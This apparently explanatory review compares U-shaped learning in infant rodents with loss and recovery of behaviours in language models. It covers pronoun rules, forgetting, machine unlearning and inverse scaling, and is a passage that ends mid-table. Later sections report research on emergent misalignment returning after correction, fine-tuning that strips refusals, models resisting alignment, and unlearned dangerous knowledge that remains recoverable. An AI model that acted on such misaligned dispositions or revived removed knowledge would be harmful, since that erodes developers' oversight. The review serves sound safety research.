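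The reminder worked only if the rat first returned to the box and later received the shock. In the earlier study, this combination could work up to four weeks after training. Rats in that study needed a working dorsal hippocampus (the upper part of the hippocampus) to form the memory but not to recover it through the reminder, so the surviving trace may lie at least partly outside this region.

### Why the rat's age matters

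Bisaz and colleagues varied the ages at which they trained and reminded the rats:

| Age at training | Age at return to the box | Age at reminder shock | Did the memory return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 19 days | 20 days | No |
| 17 days | 18 days | 20 days | No |
| 17 days | 20 days | 22 days | Yes |
| 17 days | 22 days | 24 days | Yes |
| 19 days | 20 days | 21 days | Yes |

The reminder worked only if the rats were at least 20 days old when they returned to the box. The length of the delay doesn't explain this, because the reminder worked for rats trained at 19 days old and returned one day later, but not for rats trained at 16 days old and returned three days later. The researchers conclude that the brain must reach a certain stage before it can recover the memory. Rats begin to show lasting memories of places at about the same age.

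But age at training also varied, which could explain part of the pattern. Rats trained at 16 days may have stored a weaker memory than those trained at 17 or 19 days. Training rats at 16 days and waiting until they were 20 days old to begin the reminder could have tested this directly.

The younger rats may also have forgotten the first part of the reminder before they received the second. An 18-day-old rat that returned to the box had to retain something from that visit for two days, at an age when rats forget quickly. On this explanation, a reminder better suited to young rats could have brought back the original memory. Neither explanation implies that the trace was gone, since the same reminder brought back the memory in slightly older rats with the same training.

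Other treatments have worked only after shorter delays. Guskjolen and colleagues describe a study of infant rats in which a drug that blocks inhibition between neurons restored a fear memory 10 days after training but not after 60 days. The trace might have weakened by then, or the drug might not have been strong enough to activate it. Direct stimulation worked in mice after 90 days, which favors the second possibility, but the experiments used different species and methods.

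Researchers also disagree about whether "retrieval failure" is the right description. Bisaz and colleagues argue that it can't fully explain infantile amnesia, because the animals still don't recall the memory once they are old enough to retrieve others. They think the infant hippocampus stores experiences differently, which can make the memories inaccessible later, and that early learning helps it to mature. In the 2016 study, researchers prevented the amnesia by activating either of two molecules involved in this maturation after the animals were trained.

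### Do infant memories return by themselves?

In these experiments, the memory came back only after researchers intervened. Mice that received no light still rarely froze 90 days after training, even though their brains had matured and they were back in the original chamber. Normally, therefore, the behavior is lost and does not return, unlike a child's use of "went", which follows a U-shape.

A mouse that freezes only when light activates its neurons no longer has the disposition to freeze in that chamber, even though part of the memory trace remains. A rat that has had the reminder regains the disposition to avoid the dark compartment, because it does so at later tests without further help.

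People form memories in infancy as well. Bisaz and colleagues cite work by Carolyn Rovee-Collier, who found that babies too young to speak could remember events weeks or even months after taking part in them, and that reminders made these memories last longer. Her work also suggested that a memory could be lost for good if the baby didn't retrieve it within a certain time.

Brain imaging provides some evidence that the hippocampus is involved in forming memories in infancy. In one experiment, a scanner measured activity in the hippocampus while infants looked at new photographs. Later in the session, the researchers showed each photograph again beside an unfamiliar one and recorded where the infant looked. The more active the hippocampus had been when an infant first saw a photograph, the more the infant tended to look at that photograph later.

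This is evidence that the human hippocampus can encode individual experiences at an age from which adults remember nothing, so infantile amnesia is less likely to result only from a failure to form memories. But the infants saw the photographs again within the same session, so the result can't show whether any trace lasted for months or years. Researchers would need to follow the same children for much longer, and even then a child's failure to recognize a photograph wouldn't establish that the trace was gone.

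The animal experiments also don't support claims that adults have recovered accurate memories of early childhood. The researchers knew what had happened to each animal, and either tagged the relevant neurons at the time or repeated parts of the original experience. They measured freezing, avoidance and exploration, none of which resembles a person's account of an event. *Episodic memory development* adds that infant memories in mice are less precise than adult ones, so even a surviving memory might contain little detail. Reactivating an old trace can also produce a false memory, as it did in the mice that learned to fear a chamber because of shocks they had received elsewhere.

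## Do language models lose and regain behaviors during training?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining, and some publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same test to track how one model changes from start to finish, as psychologists try to do with recordings of a child.

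The workshop paper *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) did this with a simple pronoun rule. After "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". "He" is more common in the training text, so a model that ignored the name would get this wrong. After "Tom cried because", the rule and word frequency both favor "he", so these sentences serve as a control.

Their main model had 11.5 million parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts), tiny for a language model. It trained on web text for 4,400 steps, each one an update of the weights. By step 925, it gave "she" a higher probability than "he" in 94 per cent of the test sentences with girls' names. By step 3,500, that share had fallen almost to zero, though the model still got the sentences with boys' names right. The training text still contained sentences that supported the rule, and the drop did not show up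 in the model's average error in predicting the next word. The main test has only 12 sentences with girls' names, but the same rise and fall appeared in a second test with 864 items and new wording.

### How "he" displaced "she"

Li and Sreedhar tracked the competition between the two pronouns with a measure they call the contrast margin. For a set of sentences with girls' names, it is

contrast margin = average of (ln *p*(she) − ln *p*(he)),

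where *p* is the probability the model gives to each word. If "she" has a probability of 0.2 and "he" 0.1, the margin is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is −0.69. In two of the three main web runs, the margin fell through zero within 100 steps of the collapse in accuracy. In the third it never rose high enough to count under the researchers' own rules.

They conclude that a more common pattern displaced the rule. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the accuracy score also compares the probabilities of "she" and "he", so the two measures should nearly always change together. The control sentences are more informative. A simple program that predicts each word from the previous word alone, using counts from the same web text, gets every boy's name right and every girl's name wrong. By the end, the model's answers were close to that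 pattern, as if the name made no difference.

It is less clear whether any trace of the rule remained. Li and Sreedhar use "erasure" to mean that the model can no longer handle this kind of sentence at all, and the control sentences rule that out. The model could still have lost the link between girls' names and "she". To check, the researchers tried to read the name's gender from the model's internal activity at the point where it predicts the pronoun. At the end of training they succeeded only 56 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But they had managed no more than 64 per cent while the rule was working, so the test is too weak to show that the rule was erased.

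### Which rules last

The researchers also trained models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories in which "she" follows a girl's name much more often than in the web text. They used three amounts of text and three random starting points for each collection. The rule survived in all nine TinyStories runs and in none of the nine web runs, although one web run came close, at 77 per cent. Scores on four other sets of tests, including one on irregular past tenses, were still above 80 per cent at the end of the main web runs. Li and Sreedhar attribute these differences to how often the text supports each rule.

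TinyStories differs from web text in many other ways, so they edited the text to isolate the effect of frequency. When they changed "she" to "he" after every girl's name in TinyStories, the rule was gone by the end in all three runs. When they changed about 44 per cent of cases, which left the evidence evenly balanced, none of the three runs met their criterion for displacement, but only one kept the rule securely. They then did the same with another rule, that "an" and not "a" comes before a vowel sound:

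| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Supporting examples per counterexample | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 67% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy on unrelated rules hardly changed. The results show that the balance of evidence affects whether a model ends up with a rule, but not always that it makes a model lose a rule it has already learned. When every "an" was changed, the models never learned the rule.

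### Adding the evidence back

Li and Sreedhar then tried to restore the pronoun rule in models trained on web text by adding sentences in which "she" follows a girl's name and "he" follows a boy's, at up to three times the rate found in TinyStories. None of the runs recovered the rule. One reached 92 per cent accuracy on girls' names, but they discounted it because the model no longer reliably chose "he" after boys' names.

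The extra sentences may have come too late, so the researchers tried putting them all before the collapse. One model then scored 100 per cent while the sentences lasted and got worse once they stopped. In three other runs, the researchers added the sentences only after the collapse, which is the most direct test of whether a lost rule can return. It didn't return in any of them. However, weight updates were already shrinking for most of that period, so late examples had less influence than early ones.

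Li and Sreedhar describe this as an asymmetry, in which the same edit destroys a rule but can't restore it. But the two edits weren't exact opposites. The first turned supporting examples into counterexamples and used the names that appear in the test. The second left the web text's counterexamples in place and added sentences about other names, so the model had to generalize from those names to the tested ones. Using other names prevented the model from passing by memorizing the added sentences, but a fairer comparison would also change "he" to "she" after the tested names in the web text itself.

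### Is the loss permanent?

The three main web runs end too soon to tell. The paper counts them as displaced in one table and as unstable in another, meaning that accuracy was still changing by at least 20 percentage points near the end. With 12 test sentences, a few changed answers could produce a change that large.

Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, provides a longer test because its models trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a thousand times as much text as Li and Sreedhar's model processed. Li and Sreedhar tested five sizes of Pythia, and the pronoun rule appeared early in all of them. Models with 410 million parameters or more kept the rule. The smaller models lost it and still lacked it at the end of training, despite a great deal of further training on the same kind of text.

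Li and Sreedhar recorded 42 predictions before looking at the relevant data, and report that 22 were correct, 12 were wrong and 8 could not be scored. Two of the wrong predictions bear on the paper's central claim, that one statistic predicts which rules survive. The researchers had expected the rules with the least support, relative to the competing pattern, to fail. In two of the three sets of web runs, the ranking was reversed, though each set contained only three or four usable rules. Their counting method also missed many girls' names in the web text. The results from the edited texts are still good evidence that frequency matters, but only in models of 11.5 million parameters, and nobody yet knows how much support a rule needs.

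### Declines over pretraining

Larger models can also get worse at some tasks. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight sizes of Pythia on 12 tasks, using eight checkpoints for each model. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse on eight of the tasks during training. On five of these, performance declined across the Pythia family, more steeply in larger models.

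In one of the five tasks, the model must complete a famous quotation with a changed ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" followed by "heavy". As a model learns the original quotation better, "fonder" becomes harder to override. This resembles the loss of "she" to "he", because in both cases a familiar pattern overrides what the sentence requires. Michaelov and Bergen chose their tasks because larger models were already known to do worse on them, so eight out of 12 is not an estimate of how common such declines are. Their checkpoints are also far apart, especially late in training, so they could have missed a brief drop and recovery.

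*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026), which covers 67 types of grammar test, also reports a decline. In a model with 124 million parameters, accuracy on one type, which concerns words like "himself", rose early and then gradually fell to well below chance.

Some of these changes may reflect stages that all language models go through. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with simple word counts. At first, a model's predictions mostly follow how common each word is. Next they follow which words tend to come after the previous word, and later, longer and longer sequences, up to at least five words. As the match with longer sequences improves, the match with shorter ones gets worse. The order was the same across three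 types of network and models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

A test score can therefore drop just because the model has moved to a new stage. If the most common word happens to be the right answer, a model will appear to have learned it early and lost it later. The match with short sequences also falls less in small models, which may help explain why only the smaller Pythia models lost the pronoun rule. A model that relies heavily on the previous word will tend to follow "because" with "he". But the stages alone don't explain why those models learned the rule before they lost it.

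### Drops followed by recovery

The clearest recovery in a language model comes from *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), which tested Pythia models on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The models began near 50 per cent accuracy, which is what guessing between the two names would give. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million parameters was right only 32 per cent of the time because it tended to repeat "John", but it later reached nearly 100 per cent. Its general ability to predict text improved steadily throughout the drop. Accuracy also fell below 50 per cent in nine other runs with different random starting points or orders of data.

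Dahiya and Blondin traced the change to the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Early in training, a group of heads raises the probability of the repeated name, and another head later learns to lower it. At the low point, this head directed less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John", but a thousand steps later it directed 85 per cent there. Copying only the fully trained version of this head into the model at its low point raised accuracy from 32 to 69 per cent. The recovery therefore depended on a newly trained component that counteracted the earlier ones, much as Westermann's network came to produce "told" through units that hadn't existed at first.

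This is only the second half of a U-shape, since the model had no early mastery to lose. The same is true of a test in which the model reads the capitals of two countries and has to repeat the first. Accuracy fell from 57 per cent to 8, then rose to 92.

*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) reports U-shaped curves for many points of Chinese grammar, averaged over 15 models. Accuracy dropped slightly after about 100 million tokens and then rose. For most of the grammar tested, accuracy had barely improved before the drop, so the models seem to have had little ability to lose. Small dips can also reflect noise. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model tested at 54 checkpoints, attributes changes between neighboring checkpoints on three benchmarks as much to sampling noise as to ability.

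### Test error that rises and falls again

Networks that classify images can show a different kind of recovery. Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network's error on new images can fall, rise and fall again during training, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) illustrates it with a standard set of images, 20 per cent of which had been given random labels. The network can fit those labels only by memorizing them, which can interfere with what it has learned from the correct ones.

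Later studies found that the effect depends on the number of wrong labels and the size of the network. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), error kept falling in networks of every width when no wrong labels were added. With a moderate number of wrong labels, wide networks recovered and had their lowest error at the end of training. With 10 per cent wrong labels, they recovered only partly, and their error had been lower before it rose. The amount of noise needed isn't settled, since *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes* (2022) found a faint peak in error even without added noise. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that narrow networks didn't recover within 4,000 epochs and linked this to their failure to fit all the training data. A more recent study of the effect is *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise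 Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026).

These curves are averages over many images. If error rises from 10 to 15 per cent and returns to 10, the network may be getting different images right than before. To show that it regained what it had lost, researchers would have to track its answers to individual images, just as they have to track individual children.

### Recovery before the text returns

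In all the recoveries described so far, the training data still included relevant examples. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, found a recovery that began while the network was training on something else. They trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten steps on each article, and went through the sequence five times.

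After the model moved on from the first article, its error on that article rose, as one would expect. From the second pass on, however, the error peaked around the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came round again, the model had undone more than half of the forgetting. The researchers measure this as

recovery = (peak error − error just before the article returns) / (peak error − error just after training on it).

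If the error is 1.0 just after training, peaks at 2.0 and is 1.4 just before the article returns, recovery is (2.0 − 1.4) / (2.0 − 1.0), or 60 per cent.

The effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the articles on each pass. It was much stronger in models with 410 million parameters than in those with 160 million, and it also appeared, more weakly, in language models that started from random weights. The model received one article at a time, so it couldn't have learned from the text that one follows another. Early evidence suggests that repeated training in a fixed order makes the model represent neighboring articles in similar ways, so training on one also reduces the error on the next. Training on an article helped with the one before it almost as much as with the one after.

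This is better evidence for a surviving trace than a recovery during continued teaching would be. The neighboring articles acted somewhat like the reminders that revived memories in flies and rats, although training on them also changed the weights and may have rebuilt part of what had been lost. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) recounts older work in which training small networks on unrelated associations could restore forgotten ones. But the recovery from neighboring articles depended on a fixed order, which ordinary pretraining lacks because it mixes its documents at random and seldom repeats them.

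### How often does a lost behavior return?

No one has tested a wide range of behaviors for loss and recovery during training, and existing surveys of what models learn aren't designed to. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and found that abilities appear in a similar order across models. It recorded the first checkpoint at which a model passed a given accuracy, so a later loss wouldn't affect the result. The checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, or roughly 10,000 steps for Pythia. The drop in the test with two names reached its low point by step 2,000 in the three model sizes that Dahiya and Blondin studied most closely, so a survey with this spacing could miss it.

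Dahiya and Blondin provide the best evidence on which data produce a recovery. They trained small models from scratch on encyclopedia text, replacing some of it with examples of the two-name task:

| Share of training sequences with the task | Drop below 50% and recovery? | Final accuracy with new names | Final accuracy with names from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never learned the task | 28% | 22% |
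| 5% | Yes | 90% | 100% |
| 15% | Yes | 91% | 100% |
| 30% | No drop | 76% | 100% |

The drop and recovery at 5 and 15 per cent appeared in all three runs. As in Sabatelli's wave task, the drop disappeared when the examples were common enough. Without them, the model stayed below 50 per cent. Two other models trained only on ordinary web text also did not develop a strong preference for the right name, although one trained for 200,000 steps.

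None of these studies contains a clear case of a language model that mastered a general rule, lost it and regained it during ordinary pretraining. In the two-name experiment, the models that ended up with the right answer were trained on relevant examples throughout. Such examples are probably necessary for this kind of recovery, but they aren't always sufficient, since the smaller Pythia models continued to train on similar text and still ended without the pronoun rule. Researchers could find out how often lost behaviors return by testing many rules at all 154 of Pythia's published checkpoints and recording every loss as well as every first success.

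## When a network stops showing a behavior, is it still stored?

Researchers can measure savings in artificial networks too, but fast relearning may only mean that the retraining taught the material again. A stricter test is to retrain the network on part of the lost material and see whether the rest comes back.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, tested this on a network with 10 input units, 100 middle-layer units and 10 output units. They taught it 100 random pairs of patterns, so knowing one pair didn't help in guessing another. They then trained it on five new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as much. Retraining on only 10 had a similar effect on the other 90.

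Each connection in this network had two weights, which the network added together. The slow weight held long-term knowledge. The fast weight changed quickly but shrank by 1 per cent after every update. During retraining, the fast weights canceled the damage to the slow ones, and once they had faded, the five new pairs came back. Retraining on some old memories can also restore the others in a network with only one weight per connection, but it may permanently damage the new memories.

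### Why retraining on one memory can revive another

Suppose a network has two weights and one output, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. With both weights at 3, it has learned to output 9 for inputs A (2, 1) and B (1, 2). Later training lowers both weights to 2, so both outputs fall to 6.

Retraining on A changes each weight in proportion to its input, so *w*₁ rises twice as much as *w*₂. When the weights reach 3.2 and 2.6, the output for A is 9 again. The output for B has risen to 8.4, although the retraining never included B.

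Retraining on A can also make B worse. If the later training had changed the weights to 4 and 2, the outputs would be 10 for A and 8 for B. Correcting A would then lower the weights to 3.6 and 1.8, and B's output would fall to 7.2. But if damage is equally likely in every direction, retraining on A will at first help B about four times in five.

The benefits add up when a network retrains on many memories. Hinton and Plaut calculated that in a simple network with random inputs of 0 and 1, retraining on one association helps a second about a quarter as much as retraining on the second directly. If direct retraining gives 1 unit of help, retraining on 50 associations gives one outside the group 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units. An association inside the group gets 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25, so the one outside improves 94 per cent as much. With 10 retrained associations, the same formula gives 77 per cent.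 This benefit shrinks as retraining continues.

### Forgotten facts in language models

Zheng, Cai and colleagues used a similar test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

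At each checkpoint, the researchers retrained a copy of the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the tested half was still nearly 100 per cent after the first 150 steps, and 96 per cent at the end of training on the new people. Because the facts were invented, retraining on one half could hardly have taught the model the other. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply its knowledge to a task. This differs from the sense of alignment that refers to pursuing what developers intend.

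Without the retraining, accuracy on the old questions slowly recovered to only about 20 per cent. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a clearer recovery without any old examples. The researchers trained a model on two groups of 2,000 invented people until it recalled every fact. The groups shared no possible answers, so a city that appeared in one never appeared in the other. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's set. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly returned as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

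This is U-shaped learning in a single learner, though the recovery is only partial, and continued teaching can't explain it. The researchers found that the new training had shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction for all the old facts, toward the second group's answers. Suppose that for a person in the first group, the model scores Boston at 5, another city from the first group's set at 2, and a city from the second group's set at 3. If the shift adds 4 to every city in the second set, the model gives the wrong answer with a score of 7. But Boston still scores higher than the other city from its own set, so the model hasn't lost the information that distinguishes them. When the researchers subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared.

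The shift reverses because the network rescales its internal activity to a fixed size. A large shared component therefore shrinks the details that distinguish one person from another. This does little harm while the model is still guessing the new answers, but once it has learned them, the shift becomes harmful and training reduces it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the later decline.

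The researchers also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, on 422 facts it had known before the new training. Recall fell after training on new facts about either invented people or real products, but it recovered only with the invented people. The researchers suggest that a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each set of weights restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This recovered memories that the usual cues didn't, as light did when it reactivated engram cells in mice. The explanation for the products is less certain, because they differed from the invented people in other ways.

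### Does machine unlearning remove information?

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen information, such as private data or dangerous knowledge, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews evidence that unlearned models often still reveal this information when someone rephrases a question or asks it in another language.

Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning speed has no reliable baseline. If a model relearns a fact in 50 steps, nobody knows how many steps it would have needed if the fact were gone. Deeb and Roger therefore retrained models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others that the models could not have guessed from the first set.

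They mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and three unlearning methods. The multiple-choice questions covered things the model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major events. The researchers retrained on 628 questions, tested on 157, and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

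The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three methods, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model gets 60 per cent right and guessing gets 25 per cent, a model that has lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 42 per cent. But 88 per cent is far above that, so most of the information was probably still stored.

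*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports similar recoveries in Yi-6B, another open model. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy on the data it was supposed to forget was 78.9 per cent. After two of the unlearning methods, retraining brought it back to about 77 per cent. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the researchers retrained the model on the same data it had unlearned.

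Their other results suggest that models can really lose information. After many successive unlearning requests, some models lost both the targeted knowledge and other abilities, and retraining restored neither. Xu and colleagues also found one case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting that spared the model's other knowledge. They are right to say "seemingly", because in some collapsed models retraining recovered abilities that new prompts and worked examples could not.

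Examining a model's internal activity can help, but it isn't conclusive either. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that this activity can still contain information that unlearning has stopped the model's final stage from expressing. But Deeb and Roger note that attempts to read unlearned facts from internal activity can fail even when other methods recover them.

### Recovering a disposition

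The experiments on biographies and unlearning measured facts. The same test doesn't work as well for dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Learning one person's birthplace doesn't teach a model another person's, but a few examples of refusal can teach it to refuse requests it has never seen. If refusals return after retraining, the model may therefore have recovered an old disposition or learned a new one. To tell which, researchers need to give the same retraining to a comparable model that never had the disposition.

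Zheng and colleagues found that a small amount of further training reduced how often Llama 2 7B Chat avoided complying with harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero. A few examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99 per cent. They count this as spurious forgetting, but without such a comparison we can't tell how much of the original disposition remained. Other tendencies are harder to restore. In Li and Sreedhar's small models, even many added examples failed to bring back the pronoun rule.

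*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer to a savings test for dispositions. The researchers trained models toward a behavior, trained them on something else, and then returned to the original training. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models changed in the last one. This was true of positive and negative sentiment in film reviews, and of behavior trained on a safety data set. A longer first stage might also have left more of the behavior in place, so a strict test would compare models that behave the same way at the start of the last stage.

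The same study found savings for an unwanted disposition called emergent misalignment. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too. Models that seemed to have returned to good behavior after harmless training could quickly become misaligned again. A trace of a behavior can therefore remain after the behavior disappears, whether or not developers want to keep it.

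When bad behavior disappears quickly in a study, low misalignment scores don't establish that the disposition is gone, since a displaced disposition could produce the same scores. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 35 steps of training on good examples were enough to realign a model by the main measure, although some other measures took much longer to improve. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment was low after most kinds of corrective training in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

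Correction doesn't always work even by those measures. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that most methods had limited success in making misaligned models safe again. One attempt with Llama 3.1 reduced the model's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that what looked like almost immediate realignment came largely from a difference in the length of the training responses. After correcting for this, the researchers could move models back and forth between misaligned and realigned behavior. They think some of the behavior may reflect superficial features of the training data. If so, not every such change is the return of a stored disposition.

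### Do models drift back toward their pretrained behavior?

Developers usually train dispositions such as refusal after pretraining, with far less data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models therefore tend to return to their pretrained behavior, a property they call elasticity. They compare the pretraining data and the later data to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. In their theory, further training changes a model's fit to each data set in inverse proportion to that set's size. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times larger, the fit to the later set changes 1,000 times as much. But the theory treats the model as if it had learned from all the data together, while developers train in stages.

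Ji and colleagues' first experiment used three Llama models and three data sets. They saved three checkpoints while training each model on each data set, then trained later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones and earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier checkpoint produced a lower error in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229) to 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721). This is consistent with a pull toward the pretrained state, but the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to imitate.

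In the second experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on fewer examples of the opposite kind. The models with more positive training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster during the opposite training and ended up lower. Scores also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and adds that the examples that conflict most with a model's trained behavior do the most to return the model to its earlier behavior.

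These results show that more training on a disposition doesn't necessarily make it more durable. They are weaker evidence that models drift back by themselves, because the later examples directly opposed the disposition. Training on text that neither supports nor opposes the disposition would be a better test of drift. The results are also compatible with savings, since the same extra training could make a disposition quicker to lose and quicker to relearn.

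## Why do some behaviors worsen and then improve in larger language models?

Performance can also fall and then rise across a series of language models of increasing size, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Developers train each model in the series separately, so the pattern doesn't show any one model losing and regaining a behavior. It is still relevant to U-shaped learning because the likely cause is a competition between two responses, as with "went" and "goed".

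### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, so a task on which they do worse may reveal a flaw in how developers train them. In 2022 researchers offered $250,000 in prizes for examples of inverse scaling, or worse performance as models get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that the contest drew 99 entries, of which 11 won a third prize of $5,000. None won a higher prize, in part because many entries didn't show that the failure would matter in practice.

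Entrants could test their tasks on GPT-3, so the organizers also tested them on unreleased models from other companies to exclude tasks that exploited quirks of GPT-3. They also checked the answer keys, and people agreed with at least 98 per cent of the sampled answers on every winning task.

One winning task, NeQA, consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with a "not" inserted. For example, a model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog" or "pigeon". Small models get about half the questions right, as they would by guessing. Many larger ones do worse because they associate beagles with dogs but don't account for the "not".

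Another test, Memo Trap, uses the altered quotation ("Absence makes the heart grow heavy"), and Michaelov and Bergen later ran it on Pythia. In most of the model series McKenzie and colleagues tested, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger.

The last column of this table gives the results for PaLM, a family of larger models from Google:

| Task | What the model should do | Proposed cause of failure | Trend in PaLM |
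|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistake | Memorized text | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a new ending | Memorized text | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Memorized text | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command in it | Memorized text | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid logical inference | Imitation of human errors | U-shaped |
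| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Easier competing task | Inverse |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Easier competing task | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Easier competing task | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that helps to answer a question | Easier competing task | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples | U-shaped |
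| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after many with the same answer | Misleading examples | Steady improvement |

### Six of the eleven tasks become U-shaped

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports the PaLM results. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the original contest. Performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four and improved steadily on one.

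Most of these recoveries were incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, and that the largest model scored below the smallest on Modus Tollens. Of the six tasks, only Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect recovered strongly. Wei and colleagues tested just four sizes of PaLM, so one model's score can determine whether a curve turns upward.

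A small model's high score doesn't always reflect ability. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model biased towards "Yes" scores close to 100 per cent without following the argument. Sabatelli's wave task had a similar problem, because an untrained network's output happened to lie near the exceptions.

How accuracy changes with model size depends heavily on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the accuracy curves for the four inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat. An example with step-by-step reasoning helped more, and accuracy on NeQA and Into the Unknown then rose steadily with size. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so these models must already have had much of what the tasks require. The result for Modus Tollens is less convincing, because models of every size scored almost 100 per cent after an example with reasoning but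 could have done so by copying its answer.

### How two improving abilities can produce a U

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor task". Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models master the distractor and give its answer, which is wrong for the true task. Large models master the true task as well. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and didn't test it.

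Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, expressed the idea as a formula for negated questions with two options. Let *a* be the probability that a model answers the original question correctly, and *n* the probability that it reverses its answer when the question contains "not". It gets the negated question right if it knows the original answer and reverses it, or if it gets the original wrong and fails to reverse it:

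accuracy = *an* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *n*).

Suppose five models of increasing size have these abilities:

| Model | Answers the original correctly (*a*) | Reverses its answer (*n*) | Accuracy on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 58% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |

Accuracy falls by almost half and then recovers, although neither ability ever declines. The formula can also take the form

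accuracy − ½ = 2(*a* − ½)(*n* − ½).

As long as a model reverses its answer less than half the time, learning more facts makes it worse at negated questions.

Zhang and colleagues measured both abilities in a series of OpenAI models. They tested the second by asking the models to distinguish negated questions from the originals, where guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Model | Original questions | Distinguishing negated from original | Negated questions |
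|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 50% | 48% |
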